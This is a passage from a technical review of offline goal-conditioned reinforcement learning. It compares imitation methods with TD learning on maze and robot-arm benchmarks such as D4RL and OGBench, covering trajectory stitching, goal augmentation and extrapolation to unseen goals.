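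The approximation has an error proportional to ε × L, where ε is the largest distance between two states in the same group and L limits how quickly the chance of reaching a location can change with that location. The proof covers groups of at most two states, but the ball-maze experiments divide a million transitions into 20 to 80 groups, so each group holds 12,500 to 50,000 recorded states on average. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining the idea than for predicting the results.

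Using one swap also limits how long new routes can be. If a third courier rides from C to E, augmentation can produce (A, north, C) but never (A, north, E), because a trip from A to E needs two swaps. Since the method still imitates, it also has no step that picks the best route. If joining recordings at a shared place produces both a short route and a detour to the same goal, the method will learn both, in proportion to how often each appears.

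### What the borrowed goals achieved

Augmentation improved both RvS and the Decision Transformer on five of the six ball and ant mazes. Ghugare and colleagues also tested it on four image-based tasks, three ball mazes seen from above and the two-key task. It improved RvS on all four and the Decision Transformer on three. The largest improvement they report across all ten environments is a factor of 2.5. The success rates that Luo and colleagues list for the ball mazes imply larger factors for RvS, partly because its success rate without augmentation is so close to zero. Two augmented versions of RvS reached 76% and 97% in the U-shaped maze, 21% and 55% in the medium maze, and 31% and 38% in the large one.

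This comparison is the study's best evidence about the cause of the failures. The goals changed while the network, the recorded movements and the training objective stayed the same. So the networks could represent a policy for many of the unseen pairs but lacked training examples that required one. The data-size results also support this explanation. With the augmented goals that Lei, Zhang and Wang designed, DWSL averaged 54% on 100,000 transitions, compared with 38% on 100 million without them.

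Augmentation did not solve the problem. Even the better version of RvS failed on most trips in the large maze. Luo and colleagues reached 100% success in all three ball mazes with a generative model that plans a route as a chain of overlapping short pieces and adjusts neighbouring pieces until they fit together. A model in their comparison that generated whole plans at once reached 0%, 30% and 0%.

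### Distances that ignore walls

Temporal goal augmentation needs a measure of how close states are to each other, because recordings in a continuous maze rarely pass through exactly the same state. Ghugare and colleagues used the straight-line distance between state vectors. They acknowledged that a good measure is hard to find for complex states such as images, but were surprised by how well straight-line distance worked on them. Grouping states only by their position in the maze, which uses knowledge that a program would not normally have, sometimes improved the results further. This suggests that part of the remaining failure came from the distance measure.

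Straight-line distance fails when a barrier separates two nearby places. Suppose a river runs through the courier's town and the only bridge is far away. A spot on the west bank may be 20 metres from a spot on the east bank, so k-means may put them in the same group. If one ride ended on the west bank and another passed along the east bank, augmentation will label the first ride as the beginning of a route to somewhere in the east, which adds a false instruction to the log. In terms of the theory, the river makes L very large, because moving a goal 20 metres can change the chance of reaching it from near certainty to almost nothing.

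Lei, Zhang and Wang raised this objection in 2024, with a wall in place of the river, and tested it by adding temporal augmentation to four weighted imitation methods. The augmentation did well in the U-shaped maze, but in the medium and large mazes it often did worse than a cruder method that borrows goals at random from other recordings. Their own version trains a model of how the ball moves and accepts a waypoint only if the model predicts that it leads to the original goal within one step. This version gave the best results in all three mazes, though some of the gains were minimal on image versions of the two bigger mazes. The problem was also visible in a 2025 plot by Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, where the Decision Transformer with temporal augmentation reached the goal in the medium maze but often by routes that cut through walls.

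Both papers propose competing methods, so their comparisons may favor their own designs. They disagree with Ghugare and colleagues about how well temporal augmentation works in complicated mazes, but agree that plain imitation falls short. By 2025, Lawson and colleagues were citing the experiments of Brandfonbrener and of Ghugare together as established evidence that OCBC methods do not stitch properly.

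## Experiments with goals outside the data

The maze tests withheld certain routes, but the recordings still covered every region that contained a goal. Suppose a customer wants a parcel delivered to F, a farm south of the town that no ride has reached. Joining rides can't produce the route, because no ride covers the last stretch of road. TD learning has no value to pass back to A, because the log contains no arrival at F. Relabelling doesn't help either, because it only uses places that the courier reached. The policy has to extrapolate by applying to F a rule that held for other destinations, such as heading toward the goal.

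A policy that has learned to head straight toward its goal fails if the only road there starts in another direction. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Extrapolate* that a neural network's predictions can be arbitrarily poor outside the range of its training data unless some further structure constrains them. Results on unseen goals therefore depend on both the training method and how regular the task is.

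### A point that should move towards its goal

The moving-point task is highly regular, because heading for the goal always works. Yang and colleagues trained several methods on 10 clean expert trajectories or 50 noisy ones, with most goals on the upper half of a small circle. They then tested the methods on goals all the way around that circle and around one twice as large. The table gives average success rates over five training runs, in per cent.

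| Method | Clean data, small circle | Clean data, large circle | Noisy data, small circle | Noisy data, large circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 67 | 45 | 57 | 10 |
| GCSL | 72 | 3 | 98 | 33 |
| Weighted GCSL | 82 | 40 | 96 | 81 |
| CQL with relabelled goals | 39 | 1 | 84 | 75 |

Half of the small circle is familiar, so a policy could score about 50% there without extrapolating. CQL, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, stayed in the upper half when it learned from the clean data. Retuning the strength of its penalty never raised its score on the large circle above 9%. Plain cloning reached 45% of the large circle with the same ten trajectories, so imitation extrapolated better here. With noisy data, CQL did better than cloning, because cloning copied the noise while CQL benefited from the wider coverage.

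GCSL's 3% on the large circle is odd because GCSL differs from plain cloning only in its relabelled goals. A plausible cause is that relabelling fills the training data with nearby goals. In robot tests, Yang and colleagues found that giving nearby goals extra weight slightly lowered success on unfamiliar tasks.

### Robot tasks with a missing half

Their main benchmark has nine groups of tasks for a simulated robot arm and a simulated hand. The arm reaches for a point or pushes, lifts or slides an object, and the hand brings its fingers together at a target. An RL agent that mixed in random actions supplied between 200 and 20,000 trajectories per group. In every group except the hand's, the researchers kept only the trajectories that stayed within a chosen region. In one pushing group, for example, the object starts and stays on the right side of the table.

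Each group has one familiar test, such as pushing from right to right, and one or three unfamiliar ones, for a total of nine familiar and 17 unfamiliar tests. In four of the unfamiliar tests, such as pushing from left to right, the starting position is new but the goal lies inside the recorded region, so the last column of the table below averages only the other 13. All figures are success rates in per cent, from five training runs with 200 random goals per test.

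| Method | How it uses learned values | 9 familiar tests | 17 unfamiliar tests | 13 with a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Not at all | 60 | 22 | 17 |
| GCSL | Not at all | 62 | 29 | 25 |
| Weighted GCSL | To weight recorded actions | 88 | 62 | 60 |
| Implicit Q-learning | To weight recorded actions | 89 | 60 | 56 |
| GOAT | To weight recorded actions | 91 | 71 | 68 |
| CQL | To choose actions, with a penalty | 69 | 47 | 46 |
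| MSG | To choose actions, with a penalty | 69 | 43 | 42 |

GOAT is Yang and colleagues' extension of weighted GCSL. MSG trains five value networks and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the value estimate. All methods except plain cloning use relabelled goals.

Yang and colleagues conclude that weighted imitation generalises to unseen goals better than value learning that penalises unfamiliar actions, and the average scores support them. Unweighted imitation does poorly, with GCSL and plain cloning scoring well below the value-learning methods CQL and MSG. These results are broadly consistent with the stitching tests, where value learning did better than imitation, because the imitation methods that failed in those mazes were mostly unweighted.

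The weighted methods also need a value function, which they train by TD learning. Yang and colleagues built GOAT by adding one component at a time to plain cloning. Cloning scored 22% on the 17 unfamiliar tests, and relabelling raised this to 29%. Weighting each action by its estimated advantage raised the score to 53%, and giving almost no weight to actions with low advantages raised it to 62%. Three further refinements brought it to 71%. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from using learned values to decide which recorded actions to copy.

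Weighting alone wasn't enough. GoFAR, a weighted method that doesn't relabel goals, scored 41% on the unfamiliar tests, below CQL. Adding relabelling improved its results there considerably.

### Does caution hurt generalisation?

Yang and colleagues blame CQL's penalty, known as *pessimism*. Training lowers action values that are currently high and raises the values of recorded actions. The policy then picks the action with the highest value. This protects it from overestimated values when the goal is familiar. When the goal is new, the right action may be one that was never recorded, such as pushing left from a spot where every recorded push went right, and the penalty counts against it. A weighted imitation method compares only recorded actions, then trains a network to predict an action from the state and goal. If that network has learned to push towards the goal, no penalty discourages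 it from doing so when the goal is new.

Some of their results fit this account. Raising MSG's penalty from 5 to 7 increased success on familiar tests from 68.5% to 69.9% but reduced it on unfamiliar ones from 43.1% to 39.4%. However, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 had improved both. One of GOAT's refinements also lowers value estimates, and it increased success on unfamiliar tests from 68% to 71%. Low estimates evidently do less harm when the policy learns by imitation than when it is trained to maximise them.

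The clean-data point task is better evidence than the benchmark averages that pessimism itself limits extrapolation. On the benchmark, CQL's success fell by 22 points between familiar and unfamiliar goals, while weighted GCSL's fell by 26. CQL was already 19 points behind on familiar goals, mostly because it failed at sliding objects and at the hand task, so it seems to have learned these tasks less well in general.

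Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, dispute that the amount of pessimism is what matters. They proved, for infinitely wide networks, that even extreme pessimism need not harm generalisation if it has the same symmetry as the task, and that mild pessimism can harm it if it breaks that symmetry. Their experiment used a simulated arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. They trained networks on four shoulder positions, a quarter turn apart, and tested them on others round the circle.

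Lowering the target values in the same way at all four positions raised the average test return from 0.76 to 0.99, out of a possible 1, as the targets moved further below their true values. When the lowering differed between positions, the return fell to 0.68 with targets up to 1 too low, although the arm still performed perfectly at the training positions.

This could also explain Yang and colleagues' results. Their recordings cover one side of the table, so a penalty on unrecorded actions is necessarily asymmetric. In the arm experiment, implicit Q-learning scored 0.49 with recordings from a single shoulder position, and 0.98 after Weltevrede and colleagues added a training term that made the policy respond identically to rotated inputs. But that experiment is a milder test, because its training and test positions come from the same distribution, and the remedy requires a developer to know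 the symmetry in advance.

Yang and colleagues also support imitation with a theoretical bound on how far a policy falls short of an expert. The bound is 2R/(1 − γ)² times a sum of terms, where R is the largest reward per step. One term measures how far the test pairs of start and goal differ from the training pairs, and it takes its maximum value of 2 if no test goal occurs in training. With their γ of 0.98, the bound is then at least 10,000R, while no policy can earn more than 50R. The theorem can guide the design of methods when training and test goals overlap, but it guarantees nothing for a goal outside the data.

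### Predicting from an example and a difference

A useful guarantee needs a stronger assumption about the task. Netanyahu and colleagues found one by describing each input in two parts, a training example called the *anchor* and the difference between the anchor and the new input. Suppose a robot has learned to push a cube to targets between 0 and 0.3 metres along a line, and a user asks for −0.2. A demonstration with its target at 0.05 can serve as the anchor, and the difference is −0.25. The training data already contain both the anchor and a difference of that size and direction, from the target at 0.30 to the one at 0.05, so only the combination is new.

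Predicting answers for unseen pairs still requires structure, as the maze tests showed. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that the answer is a sum of a few products, each multiplying a feature of the difference by a feature of the anchor. With a single product, the answers form a multiplication table with differences as rows and anchors as columns. If one row is 2 and 4, and the next row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6. A sum of several products works the same way but requires more known entries.

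Their theorem shows that the error on unseen combinations is at most the training error times κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴). Here M is the largest possible answer, κ describes how well the training data cover the known part of the table, and σ is small if some features are barely represented in the data. Even with κ = 1 and M = σ, the factor is 65, so the training error has to be small for the guarantee to be useful.

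Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Flow Policy*, extended the idea to robots that act from camera images, where several different movements may be correct. The policy produces an action as follows:

1. It picks a demonstration whose goal differs from the new goal by about as much as two training goals differ from each other.
2. It looks for moments in that demonstration at a similar stage of the task. A second network, trained to favour anchors that gave accurate predictions, scores them, and the policy draws one as the anchor.
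3. A fixed, pretrained vision network encodes the current images and the anchor's images. The program subtracts one description from the other, along with the robot's posture and the goal.
4. A network built from products of anchor features and difference features turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. Different noise can lead to different valid movements.

Jung and colleagues compared this with goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) that used the same vision network and method of generating movements, but no anchor. They tested five simulated tasks in seven variants: pushing a cube, moving a ball with a robot hand, rotating a pen, stacking cubes and picking up a cube. Each variant had 100 to 250 demonstrations. The unseen goals lay outside the range of the demonstrated ones, for example on the other side of the workspace. They also tested a real robot arm on putting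 a mug on a plate and inserting a pipette into a test tube. The pipette demonstrations covered 10 of the 32 holes in a rack.

| Tests | Plain GCBC, familiar goals | Plain GCBC, unseen goals | Netanyahu and colleagues' method, unseen goals | Bilinear Flow Policy, unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, exact positions as input | 93 | 43 | 86 | 96 |
| Simulation, camera images as input | 91 | 30 | 58 | 79 |
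| Real robot, camera images as input | 85 | 18 | 39 | 50 |

Plain GCBC learned the demonstrated tasks well, but its success rate fell by more than half when only the range of goals changed. On the real robot, it often failed while grasping the mug or the pipette, even though they were in the same positions as in training. An unfamiliar goal therefore disrupted even a part of the task that didn't depend on the goal. In simulation, replacing plain GCBC's simple network with a more expressive transformer lowered its success rate on unseen goals from 30% to 20%, while the same change raised the anchor-based policy's success rate from 59% to 69%.

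The guarantee for the new method depends on the product structure, which Jung and colleagues could check only indirectly. Among their trained policies, those with lower error on familiar goals also tended to have lower error on unseen ones, as the theory predicts, but this did not hold consistently for plain GCBC.

The guarantee also requires that training covers the differences, which limits how far the method can reach. In the cube example, the anchors start at 0 and no two training targets differ by more than 0.3, so familiar anchors and differences can describe goals down to −0.3 but not −0.4. The test goals stopped at −0.3, and in every simulated task they were no further outside the training range than the range is wide. On the mug task, failures became more common as the plate moved further from the demonstrated positions.

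The policy also needs the goal as a short list of numbers, such as a position or an angle. Jung and colleagues leave image and language goals to future work. Their program relies on a hand-designed rule to estimate the stage of the task.

*Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, describes a method that learns analogies between situations and applies them in new contexts. Jung and colleagues found that it reached 34% of unseen goals when given exact positions and 6% when given images. They developed a rival method, though, so their comparison may not show this one at its best. *GOPlan* trains a policy on the recordings, then fine-tunes it on trajectories generated by a learned model of the environment.

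### New goals and new skills

In these experiments, a new goal is almost always a new value of a familiar quantity, such as a position, height or angle. For example, the robot has to push left instead of right, or lift higher than in the training data. None of the experiments trained a policy on pushing and then tested it on lifting.

Sliding comes closest to requiring a new movement, because the arm must hit an object hard enough to reach a distant target. Srivastava and colleagues hoped that a method could infer this kind of movement, as in their ball-hitting analogy. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, GCSL and plain cloning reached 28% and 27% of the near targets and none of the far ones. The best method reached 29% of the far ones.

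Evidence from physical robots is even more limited. It comes only from Jung and colleagues, who tested two tasks on one arm, with a single trained policy per method and 210 trials of each method on unseen goals. Their own method's better result was 51%, on the mug.

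## Results on shared benchmarks

Most of the tests in the last two sections ran on tasks that one research group had built to answer its own question. Such tasks isolate a cause but make scores from different groups hard to compare. A shared benchmark gives every method the same recordings and tests, but any two methods differ in several ways at once, so a gap between their scores has no obvious single cause. Between 2021 and 2026, OCBC's benchmark results went from rough parity with TD learning to a large deficit, and the content of the recordings explains much of the change.

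### Rough parity on D4RL

Emmons and colleagues ran RvS on D4RL, the benchmark that most papers used at the time. In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated ant earns a reward of 1 for reaching a place in a maze. In the Gym tasks, three simulated robots run forwards, and the recorded behaviour ranges from random to expert. In the Kitchen tasks, a robot arm earns a reward for each job it finishes, such as opening a microwave or flipping a switch. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

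| Method | AntMaze, 6 datasets | Gym, 12 datasets | Kitchen, 3 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 16.7 | 39.6 | 51.5 |
| Cloning only the best recordings | 41.4 | 56.2 | 36.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 19.8 | 57.0 | – |
| RvS with a return as the outcome | 25.6 | 54.7 | 1.0 |
| RvS with a goal as the outcome | 53.5 | – | 54.0 |
| TD3+BC (TD learning) | 27.3 | 58.2 | – |
| CQL (TD learning), higher of two scores | 50.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 |

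RvS beat every TD method in the comparison on AntMaze and Kitchen when conditioned on goals, but finished eight points behind CQL on Gym when conditioned on returns. The AntMaze result surprised Emmons and colleagues because the creators of D4RL designed those mazes to test whether a method can combine parts of different recordings. The TD scores were also inconsistent. CQL's published AntMaze average was 50.6, but Emmons and colleagues got 11.4 when they ran its code, with zero on all four of the larger mazes.

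They attributed the good results to details that earlier work had not explored enough. Their network had only two layers, but each was 1,024 units wide, which is larger than usual in RL. An outcome-conditioned policy needs this capacity to represent good behaviour as well as behaviour for every poorer outcome that a user might request. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit memorisation, helped with a small set of human demonstrations in Kitchen but hurt on one Gym dataset and one AntMaze dataset. Prediction error on held-out recordings was a poor guide to these choices. In Kitchen, settings with nearly identical error had returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4, so the researchers had to test settings in the environment, which offline learning aims to avoid.

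The requested return also needed tuning. One dataset for a walking robot mixed recordings from a mediocre policy and an expert. Requesting a return of 100 produced a score of about 70, requesting 110 produced about 105, and no request produced a score in between. The policy seemed to copy one group of recordings or the other, as if it had been trained on that group alone.

The choice of outcome had the largest effect in the mazes. On the four larger ant mazes, RvS scored between 3.5 and 7.7 when conditioned on returns and between 32.4 and 67.3 when conditioned on goals. Emmons and colleagues speculated that a location helps the network generalise across space. The location is also extra information, because the developer has to know that the reward stands for reaching a particular place.

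The Kitchen scores are weaker evidence of stitching than they seem. RvS with goals scored 60.3 on one of the three datasets, even though no recording in it completes all four jobs in sequence. But the reward counts each job separately, so a policy can score roughly that much by finishing two or three jobs, without stitching. Plain cloning, which receives no goal, scored 51.5 on the same data.

RvS was weakest on poor data. On the three Gym datasets of random behaviour, it averaged 3.8 against CQL's 10.1. On the three "medium-replay" datasets, which mix recordings of very uneven quality, it averaged 57.4 against CQL's 77.1.

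In 2022 Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared six methods on nine D4RL datasets, with three training runs each, and found imitation further behind. The TD methods TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning did best on most datasets, and their lead was especially clear in the ant mazes. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues conditioned only on returns, and return-conditioned RvS had already failed in the larger mazes in the earlier study.

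Imitation did well when trained on only 25 human demonstrations of a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The Decision Transformer beat both TD methods, and TD3+BC was highly unstable because so few demonstrations cover few states. TD learning recovered with 5,000 expert recordings of the same task. These results fit the theory's distinction between coverage of returns and coverage of states and actions.

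### Test trips that were already in the recordings

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explained the TD methods' lead in the ant mazes by the need to stitch. But most of D4RL's test pairs of start and goal already occur in its recordings, which is why Ghugare and colleagues had collected new maze data. In D4RL's recordings, the ant starts in one region and walks to a goal in one of several others, and the test draws its starts and goals from similar regions, so most test pairs don't require stitching.

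In the earlier RvS experiments, Emmons and colleagues trained one policy by cloning only the recordings that ended in success, without conditioning it on an outcome. It scored 42.1 on one medium maze and 28.0 on one large maze, while a policy cloned from all the recordings scored 0 on both. The first policy could not be told where to go, so it could hardly have done so well unless many recordings covered the whole trip.

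The old scores therefore don't show whether either kind of policy can stitch, even though goal-conditioned RvS succeeded and the return-conditioned policies failed. Poor return coverage more likely caused the failures, because relatively few recordings in the larger mazes earned the reward.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *OGBench* that each D4RL ant maze tests only one pair of start and goal, which can give a misleading ranking. On two D4RL datasets for the large maze, the value method GCIQL scored 64 and 55, and another value method, QRL, scored 37 and 38. In the same maze with new recordings and five test pairs, GCIQL scored 34 and QRL scored 75. Tuning also mattered. An earlier paper had reported 20 for GCBC on one of those D4RL datasets, and Park and colleagues got 41.

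### Short recordings and long tests

Park and colleagues built the OGBench benchmark in response. It has 85 datasets in eight kinds of environment. In three, a rolling point, an ant or a humanoid robot moves through mazes. In another, an ant dribbles a football. In three more, a robot arm moves cubes, handles household objects or presses the buttons of a puzzle. In the last, a program draws pictures. The goals are always states, so the benchmark does not test return conditioning.

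Most OGBench mazes come with two datasets that differ in recording length. In the "navigate" data, each long recording shows a noisy expert walking to one random goal after another. In the "stitch" data, no recording is longer than four maze cells, and the longest tests require a method to join up to eight of them. Ghugare and colleagues' mazes kept recordings apart by region, whereas OGBench does so by limiting their length. The football task also has a stitch version, in which some recordings show the ant walking without the ball and others show it dribbling.

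Each dataset has five fixed pairs of start and goal, with small random variations, and the score is the average success rate in per cent. Park and colleagues trained every method eight times with different random seeds, or four times when the input was camera images. They spent a similar amount of tuning on each of six methods:

- **GCBC** clones the recorded actions with relabelled goals and learns no values.
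- **GCIVL** and **GCIQL** use TD learning to estimate how well the best behaviour in the data would do. GCIVL values states only, and GCIQL values actions as well.
- **QRL** learns a distance from every state to every goal that obeys the triangle inequality.
- **CRL** learns Monte Carlo values and improves on the recorded behaviour once.
- **HIQL** takes the value function of GCIVL and trains two policies from it. One proposes a nearby subgoal, and the other picks actions to reach that subgoal.

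| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, stitch data | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Ant, medium maze, stitch data | 45 | 44 | 29 | 59 | 53 | 94 |
| Ant, medium maze, stitch data, camera images | 67 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 69 | 87 |
| Ant football in an open arena, stitch data | 24 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Robot arm with two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |

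Imitation scored far lower on the large maze (3 against 67) and the two cubes (1 against 40), but on the football task GCBC had the highest score of all six methods. Its lead over GCIVL was smaller than the variation between its own training runs, but it was well ahead of GCIQL, QRL and CRL. In the medium maze seen through a camera, GCBC reached a success rate of 67 and GCIVL only 6. To reach 67, GCBC must have solved at least four of the five test pairs some of the time, since solving three pairs every time would give only 60.

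### Why imitation is only part of the explanation

HIQL and GCIVL learn their values in the same way, but HIQL scored 67 in the large maze and GCIVL scored 18. Most of HIQL's 64-point lead over GCBC therefore comes from how it turns values into actions. Park and colleagues suspect that HIQL's two specialised policies generalise better because each has a simpler task. TD learning with an ordinary single policy gained at most 15 points over GCBC in this maze.

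Another reason the two-cube task is a weak test of joining is that GCBC had not learned the basic pick-and-place movement. It scored 6 with only one cube, although the recordings are full of complete pick-and-place movements, so its score of 1 with two cubes cannot show whether it could have joined two of them. This may be partly due to how Park and colleagues produced the recordings. The scripted arm's noise at one moment depended on its noise just before, and a policy that sees only the current state cannot reproduce such a pattern.

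Comparing the two kinds of maze data is a more direct check. If missing routes were GCBC's main problem, it should do better on the long recordings than on the short ones.

| Task | GCBC, long recordings | GCBC, short recordings | HIQL, long recordings | HIQL, short recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 29 | 45 | 96 | 94 |
| Ant, large maze | 24 | 3 | 91 | 67 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 8 | 29 | 89 | 88 |
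| Ant, medium maze, camera images | 11 | 67 | 93 | 87 |
| Ant football, open arena | 5 | 24 | 58 | 15 |

GCBC did worse on the long recordings than on the short ones in four of these five tasks. Relabelling is a probable cause. If a courier rides from A to D and then on to B in one long recording, hindsight relabelling turns the ride to D into an example of how to reach B. The short recordings are more direct, so relabelling them produces fewer such detours. Only in the large ant maze did GCBC do worse on the short recordings, as a stitching failure would cause it to, and there it was already 67 points behind HIQL on the long ones. GCBC's deficit on a stitch dataset is therefore a poor measure of how badly it stitches.

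CRL's results are better evidence that methods without TD learning have difficulty joining recordings. In the four point mazes, CRL scored between 24 and 39 on long recordings, but on short ones it scored 0 in three mazes and 4 in the other. A short recording never reaches a distant goal, so CRL's Monte Carlo values miss such goals, as OCBC's labels do. In the large ant maze with camera observations, CRL led HIQL by 84 to 53 on long recordings but trailed it by 11 to 28 on short ones.

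Value methods also do poorly on some tasks. In the medium maze, GCIVL's score fell from 44 with exact positions to 6 with camera images. The images hold roughly the same information as the positions, because Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that a policy can tell where it is. The fall therefore reflects trouble with learning from images. Another maze contains teleporters that drop the agent at one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. Methods that value only states tend to credit a lucky exit to the action that led there. With the rolling point and long recordings, QRL scored 4 in this maze, HIQL 18 and GCBC 25.

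The methods also differ in their training goals. On the stitch data, Park and colleagues found it worthwhile to train the value methods' policies on goals from anywhere in the dataset. On most other data, goals from later in the same recording worked better, even for the household and puzzle tasks, which require stitching. On those tasks, the policies succeeded on some pairs of start and goal that they had never trained on, which Park and colleagues attribute to seemingly "magical" generalisation by the network. Successful value methods therefore depend in part on the same unexplained generalisation that OCBC needs.

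Data coverage can matter more than any of these differences. Success on one version of the one-cube task fell from 99% to 6% when Park and colleagues removed the noise from the actions in its expert data.

### Scores in 2026

The OGBench scores date from 2024, and the best methods have since improved on many of the tasks. *MSPR* (Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2026) proposed a value method and compared it with eight others on 12 OGBench tasks with exact positions and five with camera images. It also included experiments on five of the stitch datasets.

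| Task | GCBC | Best in 2024 | Best in the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, long recordings | 24 | 91 | 98 (MSPR) |
| Ant, giant maze, long recordings | 0 | 65 | 68 (MSPR and HIQL) |
| Robot arm with two cubes | 1 | 40 | 57 (GCIVL with a newer way of representing goals) |
| Robot arm with a 16-button puzzle | 0 | 26 | 93 (MSPR) |
| Ant, medium maze, stitch data | 45 | 94 | 93 (HIQL) |
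| Humanoid, medium maze, stitch data | 29 | 88 | 89 (HIQL) |
| Ant, large maze, stitch data, camera images | 24 | 28 | 28 (HIQL) |

On the 12 tasks with exact positions, GCBC averaged 10, HIQL 54 and MSPR 67. On the five with images, GCBC averaged 6, MSPR 68 and HIQL 75. Progress came mainly in manipulation, while the best scores on the stitch datasets did not change. Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues did not test the large ant maze with short recordings and exact positions, or the football tasks, so their paper has no newer results to compare with GCBC's 3 against 67 in the maze or its narrow win in football.

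The GCBC column is unchanged because the paper reuses published scores for that method, though it gives 64 for the medium ant maze with images and stitch data, where OGBench reported 67. The researchers reran the main TD methods with an improved setting, in which each update uses three recorded steps of reward before relying on an estimate. This raised MSPR's average on the 12 tasks from 50 to 67 and HIQL's from 50 to 54, but GCBC has no such setting. Part of the widening gap therefore reflects continued work on value methods, while the imitation baseline dates from 2024 and lacks the additions that can raise OCBC scores.

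MSPR also shows that scores can change substantially while the learning rule stays the same. It trains the network's internal representation of each state to predict the next state, the return over the rest of the recording, and the next state and action on the way to the goal. The last prediction is the GCBC objective, used here as an auxiliary loss. A TD agent that learns from this representation averaged 67 on the 12 tasks, and the same agent without these predictions averaged 46.

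On the stitch datasets, MSPR's scores fell more than HIQL's. In the medium ant maze, MSPR fell from 99 with long recordings to 78 with short ones, while HIQL fell from 96 to 93. Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues expected this kind of drop, because the returns that MSPR learns to predict come from recordings that rarely reach the goal. In the large ant maze with images and short recordings, MSPR scored 15, below GCBC's 24, and only HIQL scored higher than GCBC.

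Some of the strongest results come from methods that use neither plain cloning nor TD learning. *Planning as Descent* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2025) trained a network on relabelled recordings to score whole future trajectories by how feasible they are and how well they fit the goal. At test time, the method starts with random noise and adjusts it step by step into a trajectory with a better score. On the OGBench tasks with one cube, it reached 95% from narrow expert demonstrations, compared with 68% for the best earlier method. These tasks do not test stitching, because moving one cube takes a single pick-and-place movement.

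## Experiments that add a missing ingredient

Benchmarks compare whole methods, so to look for causes more directly, researchers add one component to an OCBC policy and repeat the test. If the score rises, the policy probably lacked what the component supplies, although extra tuning can also raise the score. An early example is temporal goal augmentation, which takes goals from other recordings. Researchers have since changed how the network encodes places, which return or value it is given as a target, which actions the recordings contain, and how strongly the goal affects the chosen action.

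### Encodings that tie a place to its successors

An OCBC network turns the state s and the goal g into two lists of numbers, the encodings φ(s) and φ(g), and picks an action from them. Monday's ride trained the policy to go north from A when the goal is B. If φ(C) lay close to φ(B), the policy would get almost the same input for C as for B and would go north from A again. At B it could copy Wednesday's ride to get the parcel to C.

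Lawson and colleagues tried to give GCBC such encodings through an extra training objective, BYOL-γ. Its target is the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For two states s and s′, it counts the future visits to s′ after leaving s and discounts the later ones:

M(s, s′) = average of [s₁ = s′] + γ[s₂ = s′] + γ²[s₃ = s′] + …

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states that follow s, and each bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a courier chooses every road by position alone, with the frequencies in the log, and so leaves A by the north road half the time. The north road leads to the bridge (s₁), then B (s₂), then C (s₃). With γ = 0.9, M(A, B) is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and M(A, C) is 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405. When the ride ends at the goal, M is also the value of the starting point for that goal.

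One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a recorded state and a later state from the same recording. The gap between them is random, with an average of 100 steps for γ = 0.99.
2. Encode both states.
3. Use a small second network to predict the later encoding from the earlier one and the action. A third network predicts backwards, from the later encoding to the earlier one.
4. Adjust the encoder and the predictors to reduce the errors, holding the target encodings fixed.
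5. Train the policy by ordinary cloning on the same encodings.

The prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every state the same encoding. The cloning step prevents this because the policy must distinguish states to copy the right actions.

Lawson and colleagues proved that this procedure approximates the successor representation when one policy produced all the data. The proof assumes finitely many states, linear networks and symmetric dynamics, where a step from one state to another is as likely as the step back. With data from several policies, the method approximates the average of their successor representations. For the courier's three rides, M(A, C) is 0 in that average because no single ride connects A and C. Any link between them has to come from the shared encoder, which relates A to B because of Monday's ride and B to C because of Wednesday's.

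The researchers compared two other ways to train the encoder. One uses a *contrastive* loss, proposed in *Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025), which pulls a state's encoding towards those of later states in the same recording and pushes it away from those of randomly drawn states. Since A and C never share a recording, training can only push their encodings apart. The other learns the successor representation by TD updates, which carry information from one recording to another. The table gives success rates in per cent on eight OGBench tasks, seven of them with short "stitch" recordings.

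| Task | Plain GCBC | With BYOL-γ | With the contrastive loss | With TD-learned successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 45 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Ant, large maze | 3 | 19 | 11 | 23 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29 | 51 | 45 | 42 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6 | 13 | 5 | 11 |
| Ant football | 24 | 25 | 14 | 22 |
| Ant, medium maze, camera images | 67 | 68 | 52 | 49 |
| Ant, large maze, camera images | 24 | 26 | 17 | 29 |
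| Household objects, camera images | 12 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Average | 26 | 35 | 27 | 32 |

BYOL-γ raised the average by nine points, and almost all of the gain came from the four mazes with exact positions. The best value method without subgoals, CRL, averaged 25 on the same tasks. When the encoder learned to predict only the next state instead of states further ahead, the average on the five tasks with exact positions fell from 34 to 23.

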